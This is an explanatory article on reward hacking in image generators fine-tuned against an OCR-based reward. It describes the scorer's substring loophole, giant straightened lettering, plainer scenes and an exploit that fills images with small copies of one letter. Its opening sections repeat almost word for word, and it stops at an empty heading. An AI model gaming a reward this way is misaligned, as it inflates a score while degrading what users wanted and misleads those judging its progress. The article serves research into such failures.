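# Reward hacking in text-to-image models trained against an OCR reader

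## How is an image generator trained to please an OCR reader?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People often want the picture to include words, such as those on a shop sign, a book cover or a meme. Models that draw convincing faces and landscapes still misspell these words, drop letters, or produce shapes that only resemble letters. Many developers have tried to fix this by training the model further against an automatic score. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, called the OCR reader, reads the finished picture. A short formula compares the result with the words in the prompt to produce a score, called the OCR reward, and training favours the pictures that score higher.

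The approach works well by its own measure. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, from 0.59 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, so the model learns from scores on its own output instead of copying examples. It makes several pictures from the same prompt and favours the higher-scoring ones.

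The score depends only on the string of characters that the OCR software returns. People also judge lettering by other qualities, and they have trouble reading different letters than the software does. So the score can rise while the lettering looks worse to them, with letters that are misshapen or much too large for the scene.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching model, as are most recent image generators. In the original training, engineers take a real picture x₀ and a block of random noise x₁ of the same size, and blend them:

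x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

The blend goes from the clean picture at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the blend, t and the picture's caption, and has to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the picture to the noise.

Generation runs the same path backwards. The software starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly uses the network to compute the velocity and moves a small step against it. This model takes 40 steps by default. The same prompt and starting noise always produce the same picture, so changing the picture for a given prompt requires a different draw of noise, which may quite possibly change the spelling too.

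The prompt steers the process through a text encoder, a language model that turns the words into lists of numbers for the image network. Spelling seems to go wrong at this step. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the prevailing explanation that information about the text degrades in the encoder, or that too little of it survives. Common encoders split text into chunks that are often whole words, so the numbers for "diamond" may capture its meaning without containing its spelling in a form the image network can use.

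One remedy is a character-level encoder. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese-English image generator from ByteDance, describes adding one called ByT5. When the team encoded the requested text with ByT5 alone, long passages came out with repeated characters and a disordered layout. They thought this happened because the text as a whole was represented poorly. The final model combines ByT5 with an ordinary language model.

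Even with a perfect encoder, the generator would still have to draw each letter. Unlike a word processor, it has no font of stored glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters) to copy from, so it forms each glyph out of noise, just as it forms leaves or fur. The original training loss plausibly makes this harder because it averages the error over the whole picture, so a missing stroke in one letter, which affects very few pixels, adds little to the loss.

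Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured how often an OCR reader finds the requested text in pictures from the base model, meaning the generator before any fine-tuning with the reward. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 32 pictures for each of 200 prompts that ask for a quoted string. The OCR reader found the exact string in 19% of the pictures. The rate was 28% for strings of at most 13 characters and 10% for strings of 17 or more. For 42 of the prompts, the reader did not find the exact string in any of the 32 pictures.

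Training against a score looked attractive partly because the base model can spell most of these strings some of the time, so training has correct outputs to reinforce.

### What the OCR reader returns

The usual reader in this work is PaddleOCR, a free software package that finds the regions of a picture containing text and converts each region into characters. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), which uses version 5 to train another kind of image generator, describes the output as a sequence of words, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

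The original Flow-GRPO set-up used an older version. Ecosyste.ms' *Flow-GRPO* (2025), a catalogue page that reproduces the project's installation notes, lists PaddleOCR 2.9.1 with the English model and with the optional angle classifier off. (That classifier detects lines of text that are upside down. It does not straighten a moderate slant.)

PaddleOCR also returns the corner coordinates of each text region. In principle, a scorer could use these to calculate the text's size, position and tilt, but the Flow-GRPO scorer discards them and keeps the characters.

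An OCR reader is meant to return the same string for a word whatever its typeface, size or colour. This consistency makes OCR useful for digitising receipts, but it also means the output omits most of what distinguishes good lettering from bad.

### The training loop

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, divide the standard reinforcement learning loop into three stages: sampling, computing rewards, and updating the model. Training with an OCR reward follows the same stages.

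1. The training program picks a prompt, and the current model generates a group of pictures from it. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24.
2. The OCR reader processes each picture and returns a string.
3. The scorer compares each string with the text that the prompt asked for and assigns a number from 0 to 1.
4. The program compares each score with the average of its group, then adjusts the network so that above-average pictures become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

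The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. In the released configuration, one round covers 48 groups, or 1,152 pictures, and no person looks at any of them.

Ordinary flow-matching generation involves no randomness after the starting noise, but reinforcement learning needs varied pictures to choose from. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every sampling step. It also cuts the number of sampling steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast. Liu and colleagues observed colour drift and blurred fine detail in the resulting pictures, and Wang and Yu found visible noise left over from the injection. The OCR reader therefore grades worse pictures than the ones a user eventually gets. Liu and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since the method only requires knowing which pictures in a group are better than the others.

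### The prompts

Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. They describe the prompt template as a sign that bears a given text in quotation marks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a rival training method in *GDRO* and use the same prompt set. They print several of the prompts, which are more detailed than this template. One asks for a vintage invitation card with "we meet never" in embossed gold, and another for a highway billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles". A third describes a jewelry store window with a sleek, modern decal announcing "diamond sale" in elegant, bold letters, among sparkling stones under soft light.

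The training file holds 19,653 prompts. The test file holds 1,018 according to Zhang and Liu, or 1,024 according to Wang and colleagues. In Zhang and Liu's sample of 200 test prompts, the requested strings run from 5 to 27 characters, excluding spaces. They are short English phrases, mostly on one sign, so results on them provide little evidence about paragraphs or about Chinese, which has far more characters, and more intricate ones.

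The prompt set is still in use. verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026), the guide to a training toolkit, directs users to it for fine-tuning Qwen-Image, a newer generator.

The jewelry prompt specifies a style of lettering, its position on the glass, a display behind the glass and a kind of light, but only the two words in quotation marks count toward the score.

### The reward formula

The reward that Liu and colleagues define is

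r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the length of the target, the text in quotation marks. N_e is the edit distance between the target and the OCR reader's output, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A perfect reading scores 1. Each error lowers the score by the same amount, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero.

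Partial credit lets the model learn from a group in which all 24 pictures contain mistakes, because a picture with one wrong letter scores higher than one with four. If only exact readings counted, all 24 would get the same score and the group would provide no training signal.

Liu and colleagues took the formula from ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0*, which used it to evaluate models rather than train them. *Seedream 2.0* called this metric the "text accuracy rate" and measured it on 180 Chinese and 180 English prompts. It also reported a hit rate, the share of target characters rendered correctly, and an "availability rate", a subjective judgement of whether the picture was acceptable, including how well the text fitted the rest of the image and how the whole image looked. A model could do better on one measure than on another. MiracleVision 5.0, a competing model, reached 65% text accuracy in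 Chinese, but the ByteDance team found that its text often looked disconnected from the background, which seriously hurt its availability.

The Seedream 2.0 technical report describes training with a text-rendering reward model that learned from human annotations. *TextRefine* (2026), a paper on editing text in product posters, lists Seedream 2.0 alongside X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT as generators whose developers used OCR-derived rewards, but this is a looser reading of Seedream 2.0's method than the technical report supports.

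I think the change of job matters more than the change of name suggests.

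## How is an image generator trained to please an OCR reader?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People often want words in the picture, such as on a shop sign, on a book cover or in a meme caption. Models that draw convincing faces and landscapes still misspell these words, drop letters, or produce shapes that only resemble letters. Many developers have tried to fix this by training the model further against an automatic score. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, called the OCR reader, reads the finished picture. A short formula compares the result with the words in the prompt to produce a score, called the OCR reward, and training favours the pictures that score higher.

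The approach works well by its own measure. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the average score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image generator, from 0.59 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flow-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method, so the model learns from scores on its own output instead of from examples to copy. The model makes several pictures from the same prompt, and training favours the higher-scoring ones.

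The score depends only on the string of characters that the OCR software returns. People also judge lettering by its appearance, and they have trouble with different letters than the software does. So the score can rise while the lettering starts to look misshapen or much too large for the scene.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching model, as are most recent image generators. In the original training, engineers take a real picture x₀ and a block of random noise x₁ of the same size, and blend them:

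x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

At t = 0 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the picture's caption, and has to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the picture to the noise.

Generation runs the same path backwards. The software starts from fresh noise, then repeatedly computes the velocity with the network and moves a small step against it, taking 40 steps by default for this model. For a given prompt, the starting noise determines the picture, and different noise gives a different picture, quite possibly with different spelling.

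The prompt steers the process through a text encoder, a language model that turns the words into lists of numbers for the image network. Spelling seems to go wrong in the encoder. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the prevailing explanation that information about the text degrades there, or that too little of it survives. The common encoders cut text into chunks that are often whole words, and a list of numbers that captures what "diamond" means may not contain its spelling in any form that the image network can use.

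One remedy is a character-level encoder. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), ByteDance's technical report on its Chinese-English image generator, describes adding one called ByT5. When the team encoded the requested text with ByT5 alone, long passages came out with repeated characters and a disordered layout, which the team attributed to a poor representation of the text as a whole. The final model combines ByT5 with an ordinary language model.

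Even with a perfect encoder, the generator would still have to draw each glyph, the shape of a character. It forms glyphs out of noise, as it does leaves or fur, whereas a word processor copies them from a font. The original training loss plausibly makes this harder, because it averages the error over the whole picture and a missing stroke in one letter affects very few pixels.

In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how well the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, spells before any fine-tuning with the reward. They generated 32 pictures for each of 200 prompts that ask for a quoted string. The OCR reader found the exact string in 19% of the pictures. The rate was 28% for strings of at most 13 characters and 10% for strings of 17 or more. For 42 of the prompts, the reader didn't find the exact string in any of the 32 pictures.

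The base model can spell most of these strings some of the time, so training against a score has successes to reinforce. This helps explain why the approach looked attractive.

### What the OCR reader returns

The usual reader in this work is PaddleOCR, a free software package that finds the text regions in a picture and converts each one into characters. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026), which applies version 5 of the package to another kind of image generator, describes the output as a sequence of words, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

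The original Flow-GRPO set-up used an older version. Ecosyste.ms' *Flow-GRPO* (2025), a catalogue page that reproduces the project's installation notes, lists PaddleOCR 2.9.1 with the English model and with the optional angle classifier off. (That classifier detects lines of text that are upside down. It does not straighten a moderate slant.)

PaddleOCR also returns the corner coordinates of each text region. A scorer could use these to calculate the text's size, position and tilt, but the Flow-GRPO scorer discards them and keeps the characters.

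An OCR reader is meant to return the same string for the same word in any typeface, size or colour. Digitising receipts requires this, but it also means that the output omits most of what distinguishes good lettering from bad.

### The training loop

*Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (Wang and Yu, 2025) divides the standard training loop into sampling, computing rewards, and updating the model. With an OCR reward, the loop works as follows.

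1. The training program picks a prompt, and the current model generates a group of pictures from it. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24.
2. The OCR reader processes each picture and returns a string.
3. The scorer compares each string with the text that the prompt asked for and assigns a number from 0 to 1.
4. The program compares each score with the average of its group, then adjusts the network so that above-average pictures become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

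The loop then repeats with the adjusted model. In the released configuration, one round covers 48 groups, or 1,152 pictures, and no person looks at any of them.

Ordinary flow-matching generation involves no randomness after the starting noise. Reinforcement learning needs varied pictures to compare, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step. It also cuts the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times as fast. Liu and colleagues observed colour drift and blurred fine detail in pictures made this way, and Wang and Yu found that some of the added noise was still visible. The OCR reader therefore grades worse pictures than the ones a user eventually gets. Liu and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since the method only needs to identify which pictures in a group are better.

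### The prompts

Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts. They describe the template as a sign bearing a given text in quotation marks, but the actual prompts are more detailed. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival training method and tests it on the same prompt set, prints several of them. One asks for a vintage invitation card with "we meet never" in embossed gold, and another for a highway billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles". A third describes a jewelry store window with a decal that reads "diamond sale" in elegant, bold letters, among sparkling stones under soft light.

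The training file holds 19,653 prompts. Zhang and Liu count 1,018 prompts in the test file, while Wang and colleagues count 1,024. In Zhang and Liu's sample of 200 test prompts, the requested strings run from 5 to 27 characters, excluding spaces. Because these are short English phrases, results on them are weak evidence about paragraphs or about Chinese, whose characters are more intricate and far more numerous.

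The prompt set is still in use. verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer* (2026), the guide to a training toolkit, directs users to it for fine-tuning Qwen-Image, a newer generator.

The jewelry prompt specifies the lettering style, the text's position on the glass, the display behind it and the lighting, but the score uses only the two words in quotation marks.

### The reward formula

The reward that Liu and colleagues define is

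r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_ref is the length of the target text, which appears in quotation marks. N_e is the edit distance between the target and the OCR reader's output, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A perfect reading scores 1. Each error lowers the score by the same amount, and the maximum keeps it from going below zero.

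Partial credit lets the model learn from a group in which all 24 pictures contain some mistake. If only exact readings counted, those pictures would all get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. With the graded score, a picture with one wrong letter scores higher than a picture with four.

Liu and colleagues took the formula from *Seedream 2.0*, which used it as an evaluation metric rather than a training reward. The ByteDance team calculated this "text accuracy rate" on 180 Chinese and 180 English prompts. They also reported a hit rate, the share of target characters rendered correctly, and an "availability rate", a subjective judgement of whether the picture was acceptable, including how well the text fitted the rest of the image. A competing model, MiracleVision 5.0, reached 65% text accuracy in Chinese, but the team found that its text often looked disconnected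 from the background, which seriously hurt its availability rate.

For training, the Seedream team describes a text-rendering reward model that learned from human annotations. *TextRefine* (2026), a paper on editing text in product posters, lists Seedream 2.0 among the generators whose developers used OCR-derived rewards, along with X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT. The technical report does not fully support that description of Seedream 2.0.

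The formula was first used alongside human judgement. In Flow-GRPO's text-rendering runs it is the only reward, although the software also accepts a weighted sum of several rewards. By early 2026, according to Zhu and colleagues, work on text rendering relied mostly on this kind of string-level score.

### The rules in the code

The released scorer applies several rules that the formula does not show. Pref-Restoration's *ocr.py*, a copy of the scorer in another project, contains them:

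- The target is whatever stands between the first pair of double quotation marks in the prompt.
- The scorer joins everything the reader found in the picture into one string, in the order in which the reader returned it.
- It converts both strings to lower case and removes the spaces.
- If the target occurs anywhere inside the joined string, the edit distance counts as zero and the picture gets full marks.
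- Otherwise the scorer computes the edit distance and caps it at the length of the target, so the reward never falls below zero.

The jewelry prompt shows how this plays out. Without the space, "diamondsale" has 11 characters, so each edit costs 1/11, or about 0.09.

| String after joining and cleaning | Edits counted | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| diamondsale | 0 | 1 |
| diam0ndsale (a zero in place of the o) | 1 | 0.91 |
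| sale | 7 | 0.36 |
| salediamond | 8 | 0.27 |
| bigdiamondsalenow | 0, because the target occurs inside | 1 |
| (nothing found) | 11 | 0 |

The code and the published formula give "bigdiamondsalenow" different scores. Turning that string into the target takes six deletions, so the formula alone would give 0.45. The code gives full marks whenever the target appears in one piece, even with extra words around it, so a window that repeats "diamond sale" three times also gets full marks. Extra letters in the middle of the target do lower the score, so "diamondbigsale", which takes three edits, scores 0.73.

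The row for "salediamond" shows the opposite error, where a readable picture scores too low. A designer might well stack the two words or set them at an angle, and a person would easily read them in the right order. If the OCR reader returns them in reverse, the picture scores lower than one that lacks the word "diamond". Zhu and colleagues name such order mismatches as a key challenge in scoring generated text, and several newer metrics match word by word to avoid them.

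The scorer fully counts any segment with a confidence above zero, so a reading with a confidence of 0.6 counts as much as one at 0.99. By contrast, *VAR RL Done Right* includes the confidences in its reward.

The same rules are also used with other readers. verl-omni's *Source code for verl_omni.utils.reward_score.genrm_ocr* repeats the lower-casing, the removal of spaces, the substring rule and the cap, but takes its string from a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images and text and answers in text. Changing the reader changes which pictures produce which strings, but the formula still measures the same thing.

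Liu and colleagues also use the reward as their measure of text accuracy, so the headline mean of 0.92 does not mean that 92% of the signs are spelled correctly. A near miss on a long string already scores above 0.9. Zhang and Liu reported the mean reward and the share of pictures with full marks separately for their 200 prompts. Training raised the mean from 0.54 to 0.92 and the share from 19% to 64%, which is still a large gain in what the OCR reader can read. Neither number shows whether the lettering also looks better, because both come from the same OCR reader as the reward.

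### What the score leaves out

If the reader returns "diamond sale" for a picture of the jewelry window, the reward is 1, even if the letters lean to one side, fill the entire window, or come out as heavy block capitals where the prompt asked for elegance. The m might be missing a stroke, the gaps between letters might be uneven, the words might float in front of the glass, and the diamonds might be a grey smear. None of this changes the reward, because the formula has no term for the lettering's appearance or placement, or for the rest of the picture.

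Those properties can still affect the score, but only by changing how accurately the OCR reader reads the text. A slant that causes a misreading lowers the score, while heavier strokes that prevent one raise it. The reward is therefore higher for text the OCR reader can read accurately, whether or not people like how it looks.

This allows errors in both directions. In a false acceptance, the reader gives the maximum score to text that people find malformed. Zhu and colleagues observed that OCR software and vision-language models rely on expectations about language and return the correct word even when a letter has a missing or misplaced stroke. *TextAlign* (2026), which proposes a different reward for text rendering, similarly objects that off-the-shelf OCR software only predicts strings and does not evaluate deformed glyphs. In an experiment on Chinese text, *TextVerifier* (2026) reports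 that training with a reward based on recognition alone raised the share of correctly drawn characters only from 0.812 to 0.822, as judged by its own checking model. Results like this have led several groups to build rewards that evaluate the glyphs themselves.

A false rejection occurs when the OCR reader gives a low score to text that people can read easily. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a trained generator produced text that looked correct to people but was too slanted for the OCR reader, and the image scored 0.50.

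An isolated error of either kind does little damage. Reward hacking occurs when training exploits such errors, so that the model's score rises in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what the score was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues use a somewhat narrower definition, in which the reward increases while image quality or diversity declines. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. The update makes high-scoring pictures more common, whether they score well because the spelling improved or because the letters now suit the OCR software.

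The standard safeguard is the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for drifting away from the base model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the trained model and the base model predict from the same half-finished picture. Liu and colleagues give it a weight of 0.04 in their text-rendering runs. Wang and Yu left it out of theirs because it slows training, and reached scores of 0.966 and 0.975 with two different samplers. The penalty depends only on how far a change moves the model from the base model, so it penalizes changes that correct spelling by the same rule as changes that spoil the typeface.

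## How does the lettering change under this training?

Researchers most often report that the words get bigger. They also describe plain backgrounds, letters with broken or warped strokes and, in one early experiment, clusters of tiny copies of a single letter. Most of this evidence comes from their remarks on sample pictures they chose themselves. They did not measure the height, weight or tilt of the letters, but they do give figures for related things, such as the share of malformed characters or how well the whole picture matches its prompt.

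### Bigger, bolder and straighter text

Wang and colleagues give the clearest account. They trained two copies of FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator from Black Forest Labs, against the OCR reward. They trained one with Flow-GRPO and the other with their own method, GDRO, which learns from a fixed stock of scored pictures. They then gave the original model and both trained copies the same prompts and starting noise, so the differences between their pictures come from the training.

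In one example, the original FLUX.1 drew the requested words at a slant and misspelled them. The GDRO copy also slanted the words, but they were spelled correctly and legible to people. The OCR reader could not handle the slant, so the picture scored 0.50 out of 1. The Flow-GRPO copy made the text larger and straightened it, which raised the score to 1.0. But the text dominated the picture, the scene lost detail, and the picture matched the rest of the prompt less well.

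Under the reward formula, a sign with half its letters wrong also scores 0.50, the same as correctly spelled but slanted text. The version whose text leaves little room for the scene gets the maximum score.

Wang and colleagues describe the same tendency in their appendix, which compares the two trained copies on ten more prompts, at a point where both averaged an OCR score of 0.87. They write that Flow-GRPO tends to make the text larger, bolder and straighter, and that other parts of the picture shrink or disappear as a result. Many of these prompts put the words on objects where lettering would normally be small or uneven, such as a sticker on a suitcase, the tape on a tennis racket, or a cape billowing in the wind. In another of their samples, a map became a giant banner with none of the features of a map.

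This observation still rests on chosen samples, but it deserves more weight than most of its kind because the team held the starting noise and the average score fixed. The comparison also shows that a model can reach a score of 0.87 without very large text, as the GDRO copy did.

The effect seems to grow as training continues. The original model's average OCR score was 0.58, while the Flow-GRPO copy reached 0.87 after 160 training steps and 0.95 after 400. Wang and colleagues describe the text at 400 steps as giant and the loss of detail as severe. They saw similar behaviour with DanceGRPO, a closely related training method.

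Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also saw larger lettering, with a different generator. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and with a version of DanceGRPO that had no KL penalty. Both runs raised the average OCR score from 0.57 to about 0.85. They found that the trained models tended to simplify the image and use "large, centralized captions". The paper does not mention bolder or straighter letters, so the evidence for those two changes comes only from Wang and colleagues.

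Some of the enlargement may be useful. A generator probably draws large letters more accurately than small ones, because each stroke covers more of the picture. If so, bigger text would raise the score partly because it has fewer spelling errors and partly because the OCR reader can read it more easily. Neither team tried to separate the two effects, for example by shrinking the enlarged words back to their original size and running the OCR reader again.

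### Many small copies of one letter

An earlier experiment produced the opposite change in size. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, aimed to redraw film poster lettering in another language with a generator while keeping its style. Their model was fine-tuned on three to five pictures of the desired style, then drew one character at a time from prompts such as "a typography of 'K'". The reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the requested character, with no edit distance because the target was a single character.

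Under this reward, the generator started to fill the picture with several small instances of the same letter. Choi and colleagues responded by multiplying the reward by a penalty:

d(n) = e^(−(n − 1))

Here n is the number of characters the OCR model detects in the picture. The reward is unchanged for one character, but falls to 37% of its value for two, 14% for three, and 5% for four.

The team mention the exploit in one sentence and do not report how often it occurred, before or after they added the penalty. Training with the penalised reward did raise accuracy, as measured by a different OCR model kept for evaluation. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.72 for English letters, from 0.40 to 0.75 for Chinese characters and from 0.22 to 0.66 for Korean ones.

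The letters shrank here but grew in the later experiments. One guess that fits both results is that training moved the letters towards a size that the OCR software handles well. Choi and colleagues reduced each picture to 25 by 25 pixels before the evaluation model processed it, because they found that such models could not interpret larger characters. If the OCR model behind the reward had the same weakness, small copies would have scored better than one large letter.

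The Flow-GRPO scorer does not penalise repeated text, so in principle a model could use the same exploit without lowering its score. But Wang and colleagues and Ye and colleagues describe large text and do not mention repeated text. The images with many small letters are best treated as an earlier result, from a task with one letter per picture and a different kind of OCR reward.

### Plainer scenes

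Large text leaves less room for the rest of the picture, and some models also simplify that part. Ye and colleagues describe the pictures from their Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO runs as over-simplified or cartoonish compared with the base model's.

The most extreme description comes from *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind *TextPecker*. They also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against the OCR reward, using a method that compares the current model with a slightly older copy of itself. In one test, they updated the older copy too quickly, and the pictures collapsed to "plain text on flat backgrounds", which satisfied the reward but left no coherent scene. They ran this test to show why the update speed matters, so the collapse is not a typical result.

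When they compared their model with those of other methods, they also found that DiffusionNFT, which reached an OCR score of 0.97, tended to produce uniform backgrounds or blurred regions around the text. They found that Flow-GRPO often produced less natural backgrounds, but this observation covers models trained to compose objects as well as models trained to render text.

*Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) found a trade-off between scene and text. The experiments again used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with DiffusionNFT and two other existing methods, AWM and DGPO. The experiments varied classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence at each step of generation.

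| Guidance | OCR score before training | OCR score after training | Luo's description of the samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | 0.12 | 0.85 to 0.97 | plain backgrounds without context |
| On | 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.76 | scene preserved, text blurry or illegible |

Turning guidance off also harms the base model, so the reward may not be responsible for all of the plainness in the first row. Luo computed an automatic aesthetic score on DrawBench, a general set of test prompts. Turning guidance off lowered the untrained model's score from 5.36 to 5.13. Training against the OCR reward with guidance off lowered it further, to between 3.52 and 4.19 depending on the method. Most of the decline therefore came with the training, and it affected pictures well beyond the signs and posters in the training prompts.

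None of these teams counted the objects or details that disappeared. The closest measure comes from Wang and colleagues, who used UnifiedReward, a model that rates pictures from 1 to 5, to grade how well pictures matched their whole prompts. The original FLUX.1 scored 3.26. The Flow-GRPO copy scored 3.29 when its OCR score was 0.87, and 3.12 when its OCR score reached 0.95. Wang and colleagues explain that better spelling improves the match at first, but the loss of other requested details later outweighs that gain. The differences are small on a five-point scale, though they are consistent with what the team saw in the samples.

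Other automatic grades are less consistent. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the average grade from ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, fell from 1.13 for the base model to 1.03 after Flow-GRPO training and 0.80 after DanceGRPO training. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that the grade rose from 0.87 to 0.95 on DrawBench prompts for Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, and fell to −0.81 for DiffusionNFT. A grade for overall appeal can rise while backgrounds lose detail, so it is a poor substitute for looking at the scenes.

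Training can also damage a picture without simplifying it. Wang and colleagues tried a version of GDRO with a weaker restraint on how far the model could move from the original, and it reached an OCR score of 0.85 after only 100 steps. The text looked right, but the pictures had visible stripes and their quality had collapsed. They treat this as a separate failure from the gradual loss of detail under Flow-GRPO. The OCR reward does not distinguish the two failures because the words remain readable in both.

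### Broken and warped strokes

For the shapes of individual letters there are proper figures, and they show an improvement on average. Zhu and colleagues, the *TextPecker* team, trained a vision-language model to mark malformed characters, including those with missing strokes, extra strokes, warping or blur. Their structural quality score is

1 − (malformed characters) / (all characters in the generated text)

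The paper compares three generators before and after Flow-GRPO training with an ordinary OCR reward. The table gives the results on the paper's own test set, which has 314 English and 417 Chinese prompts, with four pictures per prompt. The text match score measures how closely the words in the picture agree with the words requested.

| Generator and language | Structural quality, before and after | Text match, before and after |
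| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.671 → 0.940 | 0.265 → 0.462 |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 0.672 → 0.976 | 0.336 → 0.602 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 → 0.989 | 0.729 → 0.827 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 → 0.953 | 0.810 → 0.874 |

The share of malformed characters fell from about 33% to 6% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from about 33% to 2% for FLUX.1-dev. Structural quality also rose in every comparison on the three other test sets. These results suggest that an OCR reward does not generally ruin the shapes of letters.

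The size of the gain calls for some caution because the team measured it with its own model, which makes mistakes. On English test pictures, the model detected malformed characters with a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.97, so it misses few of them but flags some well-formed characters too. A second version, built on a different vision-language model, gave the trained Stable Diffusion a score of 0.907 instead of 0.940, which is still far above the untrained model's score.

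The score is the proportion of characters that are malformed, so it could also fall because the model draws less small text. If a model used to fill the background of a shop with small, garbled labels and now draws one large sign, its score will fall even if it is no better at drawing small letters. Zhu and colleagues found that OCR training reduced stray text, so this probably accounts for part of the gain, though they do not say how much.

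The defects that remain after training are easier to see in Qwen-Image, which already spelled well. Zhu and colleagues observed that the untrained version often produces blurred, distorted or misaligned text, especially where the text is small and dense. Training with the OCR reward reduced stray text, but "structural defects persist". In their examples, a page of Chinese text still had distorted and wavy lines, and the items on an English menu were poorly formed. These observations come from selected pictures, but the scores are consistent with them, as about one Chinese character in twenty was still malformed after training. The gain for Chinese was similarly small in the *TextVerifier* experiment.

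In these cases the letters were already distorted before training, and the reward did not correct them, probably because the OCR reader wrongly accepted them.

In a few cases, training also seems to have added distortion. Wang and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse pictures and ignores how far apart their scores are. The run was unstable and close to collapse, and at an OCR score of 0.82 it had introduced visible artifacts. The requested text became a watermark in one sample, and another had local distortions.

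The blurry text in Luo's guided experiments is harder to classify. Luo attributes it to a flaw in how the existing methods compute their updates, which would make training the cause. But the average OCR score was higher than the base model's 0.59, so the text as a whole had become more readable to the software. Whether or not training caused the blur, it is not reward hacking, because blurry words kept the score down.

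### Does training make text slanted?

Wang and colleagues report that Flow-GRPO straightened the text in pictures from FLUX.1-dev. In their example, the reward favored straight text: the slanted version scored 0.50 and the straightened one 1.0. People sometimes say that models trained against an OCR reader produce slanted or oddly shaped text, but on slant this direct evidence points the other way. It is only a remark about chosen samples from one generator, with no measured angles, so it shows that slant decreased in those samples but not by how much or how often.

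In the same example, the original FLUX.1 had already slanted the text, from the same prompt and starting noise. GDRO corrected the spelling but left a slant, and the picture scored low on the OCR reward. Seen alone, that picture could wrongly suggest that the training had caused the slant. Wang and colleagues do not give the angle before and after, so it may have changed somewhat in either direction. If it did increase, it did so despite the reward, which gave the result only half marks.

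Ye and colleagues compared several OCR-trained models with the base model. In the second version of their paper, the changes they mention are large, centred captions, simplified images and a cartoonish look. They do not mention slanted or misshapen letters in the results, the caption to the sample pictures or the appendix on image training. This is weak evidence about slant in either direction, because large, centred captions would fit with straighter text but can still lean.

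The wavy lines in *TextPecker* come closest to supporting the claim. They appeared in a picture from an OCR-trained Qwen-Image, but the untrained model also has trouble with distorted and misaligned text, and Zhu and colleagues say the problem remained after training. Wavy lines also differ from a slant, since a whole line can lean while its letters stay evenly spaced and well formed.

The structural quality scores also can't settle how the lettering changes. Zhu and colleagues trained their measuring model on examples of normal text generated with a rendering program. The program applied a geometric change to half of the examples, such as rotating the text by up to 10 degrees or skewing it by up to 30. The model therefore learned to treat a moderate slant as normal, so an OCR-trained generator could tilt every sign by 10 degrees and keep much the same structural score.

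Descriptions of samples show slant decreasing in one set-up, Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev. None of these experiments shows it increasing, so they don't support the idea that the direction of change depends on the set-up. Slant could still increase as a side effect of training. If an OCR reader can read moderately slanted text, the reward neither penalizes nor favors a moderate slant, and the angle of the text could drift as other things change.

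The claim about oddly shaped letters is better supported, but it conflates defects left over from the base model with defects introduced by training. OCR-trained models do produce malformed letters, though in the *TextPecker* experiments they produced fewer than the same models did before training. New distortion appears mainly in unstable runs, such as the one with DPO. Telling whether a misshapen word came from the base model or from training requires the base model's image for the same prompt and starting noise.

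## Why do OCR readers and people disagree about the same letters?

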